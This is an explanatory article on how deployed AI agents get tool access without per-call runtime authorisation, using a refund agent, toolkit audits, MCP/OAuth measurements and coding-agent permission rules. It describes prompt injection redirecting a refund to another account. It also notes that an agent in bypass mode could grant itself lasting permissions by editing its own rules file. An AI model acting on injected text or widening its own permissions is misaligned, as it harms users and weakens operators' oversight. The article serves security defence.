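# Tool access without runtime authorisation in deployed AI agents

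## How an AI agent's tool call becomes an action

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that its output can change other computer systems. The tools might search a database, send email, edit files, deploy code or move money. The model produces only text. A surrounding program, usually called the harness, runs the model, looks through its output for requests to use a tool, and carries them out. Each request, known as a tool call, names a tool and supplies its arguments.

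Developers created 177,436 agent tools between November 2024 and February 2026, according to a count cited in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources. The count covers only public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The share of these tools that take actions grew.

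Before an agent can use a tool, somebody has to grant it access, for example by putting the tool on the agent's list, storing a key where the harness can reach it, or assigning a role to the agent's account. A grant may let the agent issue refunds, but it doesn't determine whether the agent should issue a particular refund to a particular account at that moment. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public source code of three common agent toolkits and found that, by default, none of them checks this before the refund goes through.

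### One refund, step by step

Suppose a shop runs a support agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. An employee asks it to refund 40 dollars to a customer. The agent reads the customer's ticket and proposes a refund of 400 dollars to a different account.

The employee has logged in to the shop's support software, so that software could turn away staff who do not handle refunds. But the employee's request is a sentence that contains no credential for the payment service, and the employee may never have had one.

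The harness passes the sentence to the model along with descriptions of the tools that the shop has already chosen to make available. Each description gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments, which for `issue_refund` are an amount and a destination account. The harness keeps the payment key. The model normally never sees it, although an agent that can read files may find a key that someone left in one.

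Next the model writes a tool call that names `issue_refund`, the amount of 400 dollars and the other account. No refund has been issued yet, because the call is only text. The harness could still discard it or show it to the employee.

Dispatch is the step that turns the text into an action. The harness matches the tool's name against its list, checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool's code, which attaches the payment key and sends the request. A call with 400 in place of 40 passes both checks, because both are valid numbers. Just before the harness uses the key, a further check can decide whether this call, with these arguments, may go ahead now. This decision is called runtime authorisation. Security engineers divide the work between a policy decision point, which makes the decision, and a policy enforcement point, which lets the call through or stops it.

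The payment service then receives a request with the shop's valid key. It can confirm that the key allows refunds, and it may apply its own limits. It has no record of the employee or of the number 40. It pays out 400 dollars and returns a confirmation, which the harness passes back to the model as text. The model may then call another tool.

Emails, tickets and web pages also reach the model as tool results, and a stranger may have written them. When the model treats text in them as an instruction, this is called prompt injection. The 400-dollar call could have come from one line in the ticket naming a new amount and a new account, or from a simple mistake.

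*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) uses the term "execution boundary" for the line between the model deciding on an action and the action taking place, and treats it as the only place where enforcement is possible. In practice, the boundary includes several places to put a check. Surapani and colleagues list at least six, from a filter beside the model, through the harness and the tool's own code, to the service that receives the call. They say that a check placed closer to the service is better able to stop calls that take other routes, but has less of the task's context. This is a problem for the refund, because the 40 appears only at the start of the path, and the payment service, which every refund must pass through, receives only the 400.

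### Knowing the caller and allowing the call

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorisation determines whether the request is allowed. In the example, the payment service authenticated its caller correctly, because the key belonged to the shop.

The word "authorisation" has changed in meaning, which causes some of the confusion around agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), the standard early account of the subject, defines authorising as granting a principal access to information. A principal is the entity the system holds accountable, such as a user account. In that sense, authorising happens ahead of time. Surapani and colleagues use the word for a judgement on a requested action. The difference rarely matters much with ordinary software, but with an agent, a shop can truthfully say it authorised the agent to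 issue refunds even though nobody authorised a particular refund.

Mellafe Zuvic makes the same distinction inside the harness. Tool exposure, which he calls capability gating, is static and determines which tools are available to the agent, whereas runtime authorisation is dynamic and applies to a single call with its concrete values. Checking the form of the arguments falls between the two and can seem to offer more protection than it does. A schema will reject a missing account number or an amount written as a word, but it cannot distinguish the customer's account from a thief's when both are well formed. If the harness runs any call that names a listed tool and fits the schema, the model in effect authorises its own calls.

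### Two principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers, two of which recur in work on agents. Least privilege means every program and user should have only the access the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means the system checks that every access to every object is authorised.

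Least privilege is hard to apply to the refund agent. The shop can withhold the email and database tools, but not the refund tool, because the agent's job is to issue refunds. This task requires only one refund of 40 dollars to one account, but nobody could have set that limit in advance because the task didn't exist until the employee typed it. Surapani and colleagues split least privilege into several levels: which tools are visible, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments the agent may pass to it, how much data comes back, and how much access a second agent inherits when the first delegates work to it. Most of these levels depend on facts that are available only while the agent is running.

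Saltzer and Schroeder note that complete mediation, which means checking every access, requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. The payment service checks every request it receives, but it identifies only the shop as the source. This check doesn't establish what matters in this case, which is whether the call came from the employee's instruction or from a line in the ticket.

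They also advised scepticism toward designs that gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority can change in the meantime. A stored payment key is one such remembered result. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* calls the resulting problem a time-of-check-to-time-of-use vulnerability, a term from software security. The authority that someone checked when issuing the credential may have changed by the time the agent acts.

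A third principle on the list, fail-safe defaults, bears on what the harness does when no rule covers a call. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted lack of access to be the normal state, with the system identifying the conditions that permit it. Their reason was practical. A mistake in a scheme that grants permission tends to block somebody, who complains, while a mistake in a scheme that excludes tends to let something through, and nobody may notice. A harness that executes every well-formed call to a listed tool follows the principle for tools and reverses it for calls. (They offered all eight as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a breach is a reason to look closely and doesn't prove a flaw.)

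### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The best-known account of legitimate access going wrong is *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which Hardy, its author, calls "a nearly true story". Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, let customers run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it a licence to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

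Hardy rejects the obvious patches. The compiler could refuse to write output into its own directory, but someone with proper access might want output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too. He argues that the compiler failed because it had authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence from the company, and no way to specify which one applied to which file. He adds that the code for writing output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the company added the licence. Similarly, harness code that forwards the model's arguments unexamined may be harmless while the only tool looks up orders, but become dangerous once someone adds `issue_refund`.

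A program in the compiler's position is a confused deputy, meaning that someone leads it to use its legitimate access for a person who isn't entitled to the result. Ambient authority makes this possible. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. In the paper's example, a Unix program opens a file by naming it, without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on which user's account the program runs under.

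In the refund example, the harness attaches the same payment key to every refund, whatever text led the model to propose it, and nothing in the call shows why the amount is due to that account.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. This sense of the word is older and stricter than the one in "capability gating". The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without one for the billing file could not direct output there. In the shop example, the agent would receive a reference good for one 40-dollar refund to one customer, and could not use it to refund 400 dollars to another account. Surapani and colleagues found no framework in their review that applies this approach all the way from user to service, and they regard its fit with tasks stated in ordinary language as unexplored.

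### Why agents strain these ideas

Hardy's compiler was a fixed program, so it was possible, though tedious, to list every situation in which it wrote a file. An agent has no such list, because the model picks the next call after reading the result of the last one. Whoever approves the agent's access therefore approves a sequence of calls that nobody has yet seen.

Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who makes the request, the model that chooses the action, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may all be distinct. In the refund example, the employee intends to issue a refund but doesn't hold the key, and the model chooses the amount without any authority of its own. The harness holds the key but checks the amount only if someone builds in that check. The service is the last party able to refuse the call, and it has the least information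 on which to base that decision.

*SoK*, a survey of agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), attributes the problem to checking privileges only once. Conventional systems fix a program's privileges when it authenticates and assume it will then behave predictably. But an agent allowed to read email may use the same permission to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, depending on what it has just read. The survey also gives a proof that no verifier can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever break its permissions. The proof uses an agent instructed to simulate an arbitrary computer program and perform a forbidden deletion if and only if the program halts. A verifier that could always decide whether such an agent is safe would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

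The proof is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the survey draws from it. It rules out certifying every agent in advance, but a harness can still block a particular deletion when the call arrives, because that requires no prediction. The harness can easily compare 400 with 40 once it has both numbers. Shi and colleagues make a better point about sequences. A harmless-looking step may prepare a harmful one, and a check confined to the current step will miss the connection. Such a check can still catch the harmful step if that step is itself forbidden. If every step is permitted and only the combination is wrong, as when an agent reads a confidential file and then sends an email, the check also needs the history.

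*Before the Tool Call* (2026) seems to go too far in calling the gap between what agents can do and what they should do an authorisation problem and "not an alignment problem". Better training does make models propose fewer unauthorised actions, as Surapani and colleagues accept, which leaves fewer for a check to catch. But training can't guarantee compliance, and it leaves no record that anyone decided to allow an action. Mellafe Zuvic more usefully observes that a check on the call doesn't depend on why the model made it. The same check would have stopped the refund agent's payment whether someone had manipulated the agent or it had misread a digit, though strictly only the first case makes it a confused deputy.

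### The problem and its names

An operator gives an agent access to a tool before any task exists. When a user asks for something specific, the model proposes a call based on that request and whatever else it has read. The harness checks that the tool is on the list and the arguments are well formed, then attaches the operator's credential. The service checks that the credential is valid. Every component can work as designed and a $400 payment can still go to the wrong account, because no component compares the call with what the user wanted.

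The literature has no settled name for tool access without runtime authorisation. Some terms refer to the missing decision. *Before the Tool Call* uses "authorisation gap", and Surapani and colleagues use "runtime enforcement gap". *Faramesh* (2026) uses "autonomy gap" to mean that agents can reach the point of executing an action faster than policies or reviewers can decide whether it should occur. Other terms refer to a poor fit between access and need. Shi and colleagues call it a "trust-authorisation mismatch". *AgentKernel* (2026) uses "execution gaps" for cases where an agent holds broad, slow-changing permissions but its tasks need narrow, short-lived ones. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) says security teams should log, assign and fix a lasting gap between an agent's mandate and its authority as they would any other vulnerability. It identifies the work of Wu and colleagues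 as the closest academic concept.

*The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the divergence between what a principal means to authorise and what the agent ends up executing. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) uses a related term, "authorisation misalignment", for agents acting outside what the user authorised. Both terms describe outcomes, which don't establish whether the agent's actions were checked. An agent may do only what its user wanted without any check, and even a strict check can fail to prevent a wrong action if it enforces a bad rule.

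Wu and colleagues trace the gap to three sources, using the example of a woman who asks an agent to book an economy flight for the next morning for under 250 dollars. First, she may give an incomplete instruction, such as by not saying whether the limit covers taxes and fees. Second, outside material may redirect the agent, such as a banner on the booking site recommending business class. Third, the constraints may get lost when several agents share the task. For example, one agent keeps to the morning departure, another picks an economy ticket listed at 235 dollars, and a booking service adds 28 dollars in taxes and seat fees without checking the budget. The final charge is 263 dollars, even though each step looks acceptable by itself.

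The incomplete instruction is the hardest of the three for any check to correct. Wu and colleagues stress that the agent cannot observe what its principal intended, only the instructions and constraints the principal conveyed. A check before execution has the same limitation. It can compare a 400-dollar refund with the employee's words, provided the harness has kept them and can turn them into a rule. If the employee had typed only "sort out this customer's refund", the check would have no 40-dollar figure to compare the 400 with.

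## How tool access is granted before the work begins

The shop had to decide what its refund agent could reach when it set the agent up, before any employee had typed a request. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the operator, here the shop, which picks the tools and supplies the credentials, from the user, who asks for the work. The operator and the user may not be entitled to the same things. The shop may give a refund tool to an agent that a trainee uses, although it wouldn't let the trainee issue refunds by hand. With some kinds of grant, the user also gives access, for example by agreeing to a consent screen.

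### Six kinds of grant

The simplest way to grant tool access is to list the tools in the harness's code. If a developer registers only `look_up_order` and `issue_refund`, the model can call only those two tools. The list fixes the tools' names and the form of their arguments until somebody edits the code. It doesn't identify a user, and the model supplies the order, the amount and the account when it calls a tool.

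Most of these tools also need a credential, often an API key that the developer stores in an environment variable (a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts). The key identifies the owner's account, carries whatever permissions the owner chose, and often has no expiry date. Stripe, the payments company, tells users of its Python toolkit for agents to configure it with the account's secret key. It strongly recommends a key with restricted permissions but doesn't require one. Neither kind of key identifies the employee who requests an action.

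With OAuth, the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons, the user grants access through a consent screen. The user logs in to a service, reads which permissions an application wants and agrees, and the service then issues the application a token. These permissions, known as scopes, name categories of action such as `files:read` or `billing:write`. The token is limited to that user, application and set of scopes, and it expires at a set time.

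The expiry time may limit access less than it appears to, because the service can also issue a refresh token, which the application exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, expects refresh tokens to matter more with agents, which may keep working long after the user's first interaction. Some services limit the total length of a session. On Stripe's server for agents, an OAuth session ends after 14 days however often the client refreshes it, according to the company's documentation, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. Even with such a limit, a user who grants `billing:write` does not know which refunds the agent will later propose.

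A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can give an agent access to a large part of a service in one step. The developer gives the agent the server's address, and the server supplies the list of tools. Stripe's server includes a tool called `stripe_api_write`, which covers every supported method that creates, changes or deletes something, from updating a customer to cancelling a subscription. Stripe does this to open up much of its API without filling the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. But because all of these actions share a single entry, a developer who wants to apply least privilege can't remove only some of them from the tool list, and has to narrow the key or the OAuth grant instead.

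A cloud role is a named set of permissions that a cloud provider lets a running program assume, so the developer doesn't have to store a key. The provider typically issues short-lived credentials and renews them for as long as the program holds the role. A role can be more specific than a typical OAuth scope because it can name the single storage area or service that the agent may access. The operator can therefore fix part of the target in advance, but nobody can know at that point which version of the software the agent will try to deploy there, or whether anyone will want it deployed that day.

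Access through the user's own logged-in session specifies the least in advance, because nobody has drawn up a list of tools or scopes for it. An agent operating a browser in which the user has already signed in can do anything the user could do on the site until the session ends. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), an article from a company that sells login and permission software, points out that session tokens assume a bounded, interactive flow. For instance, a shop's confirmation page protects the buyer only if somebody reads the address on it before clicking.

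### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

*Authorization* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, makes authorisation optional. Programs that run on the user's machine and communicate directly with the harness should take their credentials from the environment, so they again rely on a stored key. The specification defines a version of OAuth for servers that an agent reaches over the web.

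The client, the part of the harness that talks to the server, first sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and can name the scopes the request requires. If the server names none, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. Under the specification, this list is meant to be the minimum for basic use, but each server's developer decides what goes on it. The client then opens a consent page. Once the user agrees, the client receives a token for that one server and must attach it to every later request. The server must reject tokens issued for any other server. When a later request needs another scope, the server can refuse it and name the missing scope, and the client then requests a new token that covers the old scopes and the new one.

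This is much stricter than using a key that never expires. On every request, the server checks that the token is valid, that it is meant for this server and that its scopes are broad enough. The specification also lets a server determine the required scopes from a request's arguments, so a server could require an extra scope for refunds above 100 dollars. The server's developer decides whether to do this, and once the user has agreed to the extra scope, the new token also covers the next large refund.

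Many servers have not adopted OAuth. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, collected candidates from two search engines for internet-connected systems, sent each one an MCP handshake, and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of a random sample of the open servers were tests or demonstrations, so the 40% figure overstates how many sensitive systems are open. However, one open server was a company's internal customer-records server, which let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records.

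*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 servers (92%) lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger count. Some of the 380 used fixed tokens or keys instead, but some of those tokens were empty or easy to guess. In a wider pool of 640 servers, the study also found 687 tools that advertised the ability to run operating-system commands and required no credential.

Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they could test from end to end. All of these servers let new clients register automatically, so they may not represent the rest. Eighty-one of the 119 MCP servers also connected to another service and held a second grant there on the user's behalf, which puts the service that finally acts one step further from the user's request.

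These failures are serious, but they mostly concern authentication. Fixing all of them would keep strangers out of the servers but wouldn't limit what the refund agent does with valid credentials.

### One permission, two acts

The same grant covers both acts the user wants and acts that would horrify them, and this applies to much more than refunds.

| What the grant allows | A wanted act | An unwanted act | Where they differ |
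|---|---|---|---|
| Sending email from the user's account | Sending meeting notes to the project team | Sending the same notes to a competitor | Recipient |
| Releasing software to the live website | Releasing the version the team approved | Releasing an unfinished version | Version |
| Deleting files in a storage area | Removing last week's test output | Removing the only copy of customer records | Target |
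| Paying from the company account | Ordering ten printer cartridges | Ordering a thousand | Quantity |

An operator can separate some of these pairs in advance. Deletion is the easiest, because the operator can move test output to a separate storage area and grant deletion only there. For deployment, the operator could confine the agent to a test environment, but somebody else would then have to do the releases. Restricting email to the company's own domain would keep the notes from the competitor, but it wouldn't stop the agent from sending salary figures to the entire staff, and it would be useless for an agent that has to write to customers. A spending limit would block the order for a thousand cartridges but would still allow an order for ten that nobody needed.

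Operators can base a grant on facts that stay the same between tasks, such as where the backups are, but the purpose of an action changes with every task. Auth0 gives the example of a support agent with the scope `billing:write`. A user asks for a full refund on a 10,000-dollar order, and the agent pays it. Auth0 treats this as a failure because the agent was meant for small goodwill refunds. The same call would have been correct if the shop had owed the customer the full amount, and the scope would have been the same.

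### What three toolkits do with a proposed call

If the grant cannot settle the matter, a check could still do so when the call arrives. In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic looked for such a check in three common toolkits and found that none had one by default. He asked whether each toolkit runs a deterministic check on the actual argument values after the model writes a tool call and before the call has any effect. He also asked whether that check fails closed, meaning that it refuses the call whenever it cannot reach a decision. He tied the audit to exact saved versions of the public source code so that others can repeat it.

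LangChain and LangGraph are related toolkits for building agents. In LangChain's older path, a parser turns the model's output into an object with a tool's name and input. The dispatcher looks up the name in a table of registered tools and runs the matching tool. LangGraph performs the same lookup in its `ToolNode` component. The tool code they share usually checks the form of the input and then runs the tool, with no policy check in between.

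Developers can attach callbacks, functions that run when a tool starts, but Mellafe Zuvic counts these as a way of observing the call, because a callback's return value doesn't reliably block it. *Before the Tool Call* lists LangChain's tool-start callback as the point where its authorisation check runs, so a developer who puts a check there should test that a refusal stops the tool.

LlamaIndex, another agent toolkit, builds a similar table, checks that the tool name the model chose is in it, and passes the model's arguments to that tool. If the name is missing, it sends the model a "tool not found" message and doesn't treat the attempt as a security event.

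The Stripe Agent Toolkit deals most directly with real money. Its two limits are a fixed list of permitted actions and the permissions on the API key. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, currency, customer, payment and redirect URL that the model supplies.

To confirm that the missing check has consequences, Mellafe Zuvic built a mock shop in LangChain with a tool that changes the account receiving the shop's payouts. He fed in a fixed tool call that named an attacker's account. LangChain's normal path made the change, and a companion test in LlamaIndex showed the same gap. ScopeGate, a rule checker he proposes in the same paper, refused the identical call. Because he wrote the call himself, the test shows how the dispatcher handles a bad call but does not measure how often a model would write one.

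One independent researcher did this work, and he also publishes the proposed remedy. He read only public code, attacked no live service and doesn't claim to have found a formally registered vulnerability. Stripe's remote server may perform checks that the public toolkit lacks.

A deployed agent may also differ from the default, because developers can write a check into the tool's own code or add an approval step. Some evidently write their own checks. *Before the Tool Call* cites an industry survey in which 27.2% of engineering teams had abandoned their framework's authorisation and gone back to custom, hard-coded logic. That figure comes second-hand from a company that sells authorisation software, and it doesn't measure how good the custom logic is. Still, it is a reason not to read the audit as a count of unprotected agents.

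The makers of general toolkits can fairly say that they cannot know which accounts a particular shop pays, so LangChain could not have shipped with a rule containing the right account number. But a toolkit could block any tool that moves money until the developer either supplies a rule or deliberately switches the check off. A missing rule would then cause an error on the first day, whereas under the present defaults the developer may never notice it.

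### Whether the defaults have changed

LangChain also appears to let agents use tools without review by default. Its *Human in the loop* describes an approval step that developers must add to the agent and configure with a list of tools. Tools that aren't on the list run without review.

However, the approval step has become more precise. From version 1.3.3, a developer can attach a function that checks a call's arguments to control whether a person must review it, which makes a rule such as "ask about refunds over 100 dollars" easy to write. LangChain warns that this function runs again after the person has answered. If the second run returns that no review is needed, the tool runs even if the person rejected the call. A rule that depends on the time of day or on a running total could plausibly fail this way.

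LlamaIndex's *ChangeLog* (2026) lists one core release, from August 2026, since the audited version, and none of its entries records a new authorisation check on tool calls. The entries are terse, so this is weaker evidence than a fresh reading of the code would be. Whoever writes the tool must still add any human approval step. LlamaIndex's *Human in the loop* describes a method in which the tool emits an event requesting input and waits for a reply. If the tool's author leaves this step out, the tool runs without waiting for approval.

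Stripe has gone further on its remote server. Its documentation marks refunds and money transfers "Human confirmation", but not subscription cancellations. It also advises users to turn on their client's approval setting so that they can review calls before they run. From December 2026, the server will stop accepting secret keys with full access. Mellafe Zuvic didn't audit the remote server, so these measures neither confirm nor overturn what he found in the toolkit. But an agent that issues refunds through the server gets a safeguard that the audited toolkit code doesn't supply.

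### Why developers grant more than a task needs

Developers grant broad access partly because they can't predict which tools an agent will call. Auth0 notes that two runs of the same prompt on the same data can produce different sequences of tool calls. A developer who wanted to give a support agent only the access it needs would have to guess whether it will read an older conversation, open a ticket for a colleague or post an update to the team. If the developer grants too little access, the agent stops partway through the task, perhaps after issuing a refund but before recording it in the ticket.

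Even a developer who knows exactly what the agent should do may find no scope that permits only that. In Auth0's example, the support agent holds `billing:write` because the service offers no other billing scope. That scope lets the agent refund any amount, change any customer's payment method and cancel any subscription. The service could split it, but separate scopes for every action and range of amounts would soon become unmanageable. Auth0 therefore advises against writing a limit such as 50 dollars into a scope. It would instead put the limit in a policy that the runtime checks on each request.

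A missing permission is also much easier to notice than an excessive one, which causes no error until something goes wrong. A missing permission causes an error as soon as the agent needs it, and if the agent is working overnight, there may be nobody around to approve a wider grant. Under the Model Context Protocol's specification, servers should request all the scopes for an operation together, because requesting them one by one repeatedly sends the user back to the consent page. Saltzer and Schroeder counted on blocked users to complain, but a developer with a deadline can resolve a complaint most quickly by granting more access.

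Habit probably also plays a part. Auth0 writes that most teams begin with the methods they already know, such as long-lived keys and consent screens designed for people. This is plausible, and Auth0 sees many such systems, but it gives no figures to support the claim and sells an alternative.

### Restrictions that already exist

A valid credential can be limited to certain actions. According to Stripe's *API permissions reference*, each permission on a restricted key allows certain methods on certain resources, so a shop can give its agent a key that can issue refunds but not change subscriptions. Cloud roles often add conditions, for example on the network address a request comes from. Surapani and colleagues describe a general form of this, attribute-based access control, which considers attributes of the requester, the object, the action and the environment. OAuth and related standards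 can also limit an agent's calls, because a service that enforces scopes rejects every call outside them. *Before the Tool Call* understates this when it describes these standards as ways of identifying an agent rather than determining which calls it may make.

These restrictions have an advantage over controls in the harness because the service itself enforces them, so a manipulated agent cannot get round them with the same credential. They may be enough to prevent some harms. For example, if an agent's role has no permission to delete backups and the agent can't obtain another role, it won't delete them, whatever text it has read.

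Restricting permissions in advance helps less when the agent needs the permission for its ordinary work. A permission that specifies only a method and a resource cannot restrict the amount or the recipient. Some services can issue narrower tokens that do, but somebody still has to supply the right values. If a shop limits its agent to 500 dollars per refund, a mistaken 400-dollar refund goes through. If it sets the limit at 40 dollars, the agent cannot pay a customer who is owed 60.

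## How permissions persist and grow after they are granted

An agent's access usually grows beyond what the operator first set. This happens when users approve an action and tell the harness to stop asking about it, or when the agent finds credentials or creates accounts during a task. Much of this added access is standing permission, which remains valid after the action or task it was granted for.

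### From one approval to a stored rule

Coding agents show the process most clearly, because they run commands on a developer's own machine and usually ask before running one that could change something. Anthropic documents this process for Claude Code, its coding agent. When the model proposes `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the harness shows the developer the command and offers several answers. "Yes" covers that one call. "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" adds a rule to a settings file in the project's repository, the folder that holds its code and history. The rule applies to every later session in that repository. An approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

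The asterisk stands for any text, so the developer has approved `npm test` with whatever options the model later adds. When the model proposes another command, the harness compares the command's text with the stored rules. It looks first for a rule that forbids the command, then for one that requires asking the developer, then for one that allows it, and applies the first match. It does not check which task the developer was working on when they gave the approval.

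If the model joins two commands, as in `git status && npm test`, the harness splits them and checks each one, so permission for one doesn't extend to the other. It also splits them when it saves an approval. If a developer permanently approves this pair, the harness saves a rule for `npm test` alone, since `git status` only reads and needs no rule. The model can then run `npm test` after a different command, even if the developer never saw the two together.

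Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in much the same way but stores permissions in the user's own settings folder. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, the harness writes an approved command to a file there, and later runs skip the prompt. Codex matches commands by their opening words, so a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change, also covers those words followed by any number or option, but not a command with an option inserted before `view`. An allowed command also runs outside Codex's sandbox, the restricted environment that normally limits what a command can access.

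*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) compares three scopes for an "always allow" rule. A rule for the exact command is safest but leads to more repeat prompts. A rule for the command's opening words leads to fewer, and a rule for a whole tool covers anything the tool can do. The work also advises storing the rules where the model cannot write, because an agent that can edit its own rules can grant itself more permissions. Claude Code's bypass mode makes such edits possible because it skips prompts even for changes to the protected `.claude` folder, where the harness saves project rules. An agent could therefore add a permission that still applies after the developer turns the prompts back on. Anthropic tells users to run this mode only in isolated environments.

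How much a prefix covers depends on the program. `npm test *` is fairly narrow, but Anthropic warns that `devbox run *`, which looks similar, also matches `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the contents of the current folder. The rules OpenAI uses for its own engineers, shown in *Running Codex safely*, allow `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs`, which inspect a cluster of servers, and leave out the rest of `kubectl`, which can also delete things on the cluster.

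### What eight coding agents keep

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, examined eight coding agents to find out what stays permitted after a user approves an action. They traced each agent's source code from the point where the user answers a prompt to the point where the harness determines whether to prompt again. They checked their reading of the code by approving an action, then repeating it with one detail changed at a time.

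Four of the agents store rules that allow later commands. To see how quickly such rules add up, Zhang and colleagues let them accumulate over ordinary tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line exercises, and tested them on actions from other tasks. With *h* as the number of earlier tasks, they measured:

Pr[action allowed after *h* tasks | action not allowed with no earlier approvals]

This is the share of actions that a fresh agent would have stopped to ask about but that now run without a question.

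| Agent | What a stored rule names | Where the rule applies | Share running without a question after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | The tool | Later sessions | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | The program | Later sessions | 84% |
| Codex | The opening words of the command | Later sessions in any project | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command | The same project | 11% |

Goose reached 100% after one task. It stores only the name of the tool, so approving one shell command approves all others. Gemini CLI stores the name of the program, so a user who approves `chmod 644 note.txt`, which changes the access rights on one file, also approves `chmod` on any other file. Gemini CLI's share rose from 12% after one task to 44% after two.

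Codex and OpenCode ended up with almost the same figure, although one stores a command prefix and the other the whole command. Zhang and colleagues conclude that growth also depends on how much later work resembles earlier work. The tasks in Terminal-Bench are largely unrelated, so a developer who repeats the same few commands in one project would probably see both figures rise faster. A developer who always answers "yes, once" would accumulate no stored permissions.

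Of the other four agents, Cline and Continue store approval state in configuration, as a setting for a whole capability or a policy for a tool. OpenHands keeps an approval only within the conversation, and Aider stores refusals. Claude Code was not in the comparison, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it combines prefix matching, as in Codex, with a limit to one project, as in OpenCode.

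Zhang and colleagues also found that leftover approvals make attacks on agents succeed more often, even when each stored approval covers only one exact resource. Narrow matching cannot fully solve the problem, because a rule records only part of what the user knew when approving the command. A Codex rule stores the command's opening words, but not the task, the project or the reason for approval. If a user approves `python3 runner.py` and a colleague later rewrites `runner.py`, the command still matches the rule but runs a program the user has never seen.

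### How broad the rules are in use

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives data on the permission rules users had stored in June 2026, two months before the company made an automated reviewer the default on most individual and team plans. Of the people actively using Claude Code from the command line, 49.5% had written a rule allowing shell commands. Five per cent allowed all shell commands. Another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which run whatever code they receive.

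Anthropic calls the interpreter rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything, which seems right because a model that may not run a delete command directly can delete the same files with one line of Python. If the 5% and the 43% are both shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, then almost everyone who had written a rule had at least one that amounts to full shell access. The share of users with rules was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

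A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, with permission prompts switched off. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. That figure is less informative because it groups users who once approved `npm test *` with users who run everything unchecked.

These numbers come from one vendor, which published them to argue for replacing the prompts. They also don't show where the sessions ran, and some of the bypassed ones may have been in disposable containers with nothing valuable in reach, as Anthropic recommends. Still, the settings files record what people did, which is better evidence than self-reports.

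*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 69.2% said they were less likely to grant permission to delete files. Presumably many people with this reluctance also have a rule that lets an agent run Python, which implicitly lets it delete files. In the same survey, 57.0% were more likely to grant a permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor because of experience or reputation. This suggests that months of uneventful use would tend to widen an agent's permissions even when its work hasn't changed.

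### Ending a permission when the work ends

The most direct remedy is to make each permission expire when the task that needed it ends. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, built a monitor called PORTICO that does this for coding agents. In his main example, an agent has to carry a new timeout setting from one source file to another. A task contract, written before the work starts, lists the files and commands the agent can use from the start, those it may request later, and the event that ends each temporary grant.

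The agent begins with the first file and its tests. When it requests the second file, the monitor finds a matching line in the contract and issues a handle, a temporary reference valid only for that file and that use. The agent makes its edit. When the tests pass, the grant closes, and the monitor removes the handle from the list of actions the model can choose and refuses any attempt to reuse it. The file's name may still be in the model's context, but the model needs a new grant to act on the file again.

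Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the tasks equally well. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse access after it should have ended, while the other system permitted all ten. Because the second system could not withdraw access, the result mainly confirms that revocation works and did not interfere with these tasks. Ten constructed cases cannot establish how often an agent would misuse leftover access.

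Much of the effort goes into writing a contract for each task and defining an event that reliably marks the end of each subtask. Passing tests are a convenient signal in software, but a support agent's work often has no equivalent. Every tool must also go through the monitor, which has to determine in advance what each call will touch. This is hard for a shell, where a short command can affect many files.

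Zhang and colleagues point out that limiting each approval to one task removes the convenience of stored approvals, because users must approve again for every later task. Agents that run on a schedule are affected most, because with no user present they must either rely on stored approvals or stop. Zhang and colleagues suggest storing each approval with the circumstances that made it safe, and asking again only when those circumstances have changed. They do not specify which circumstances a harness should record.

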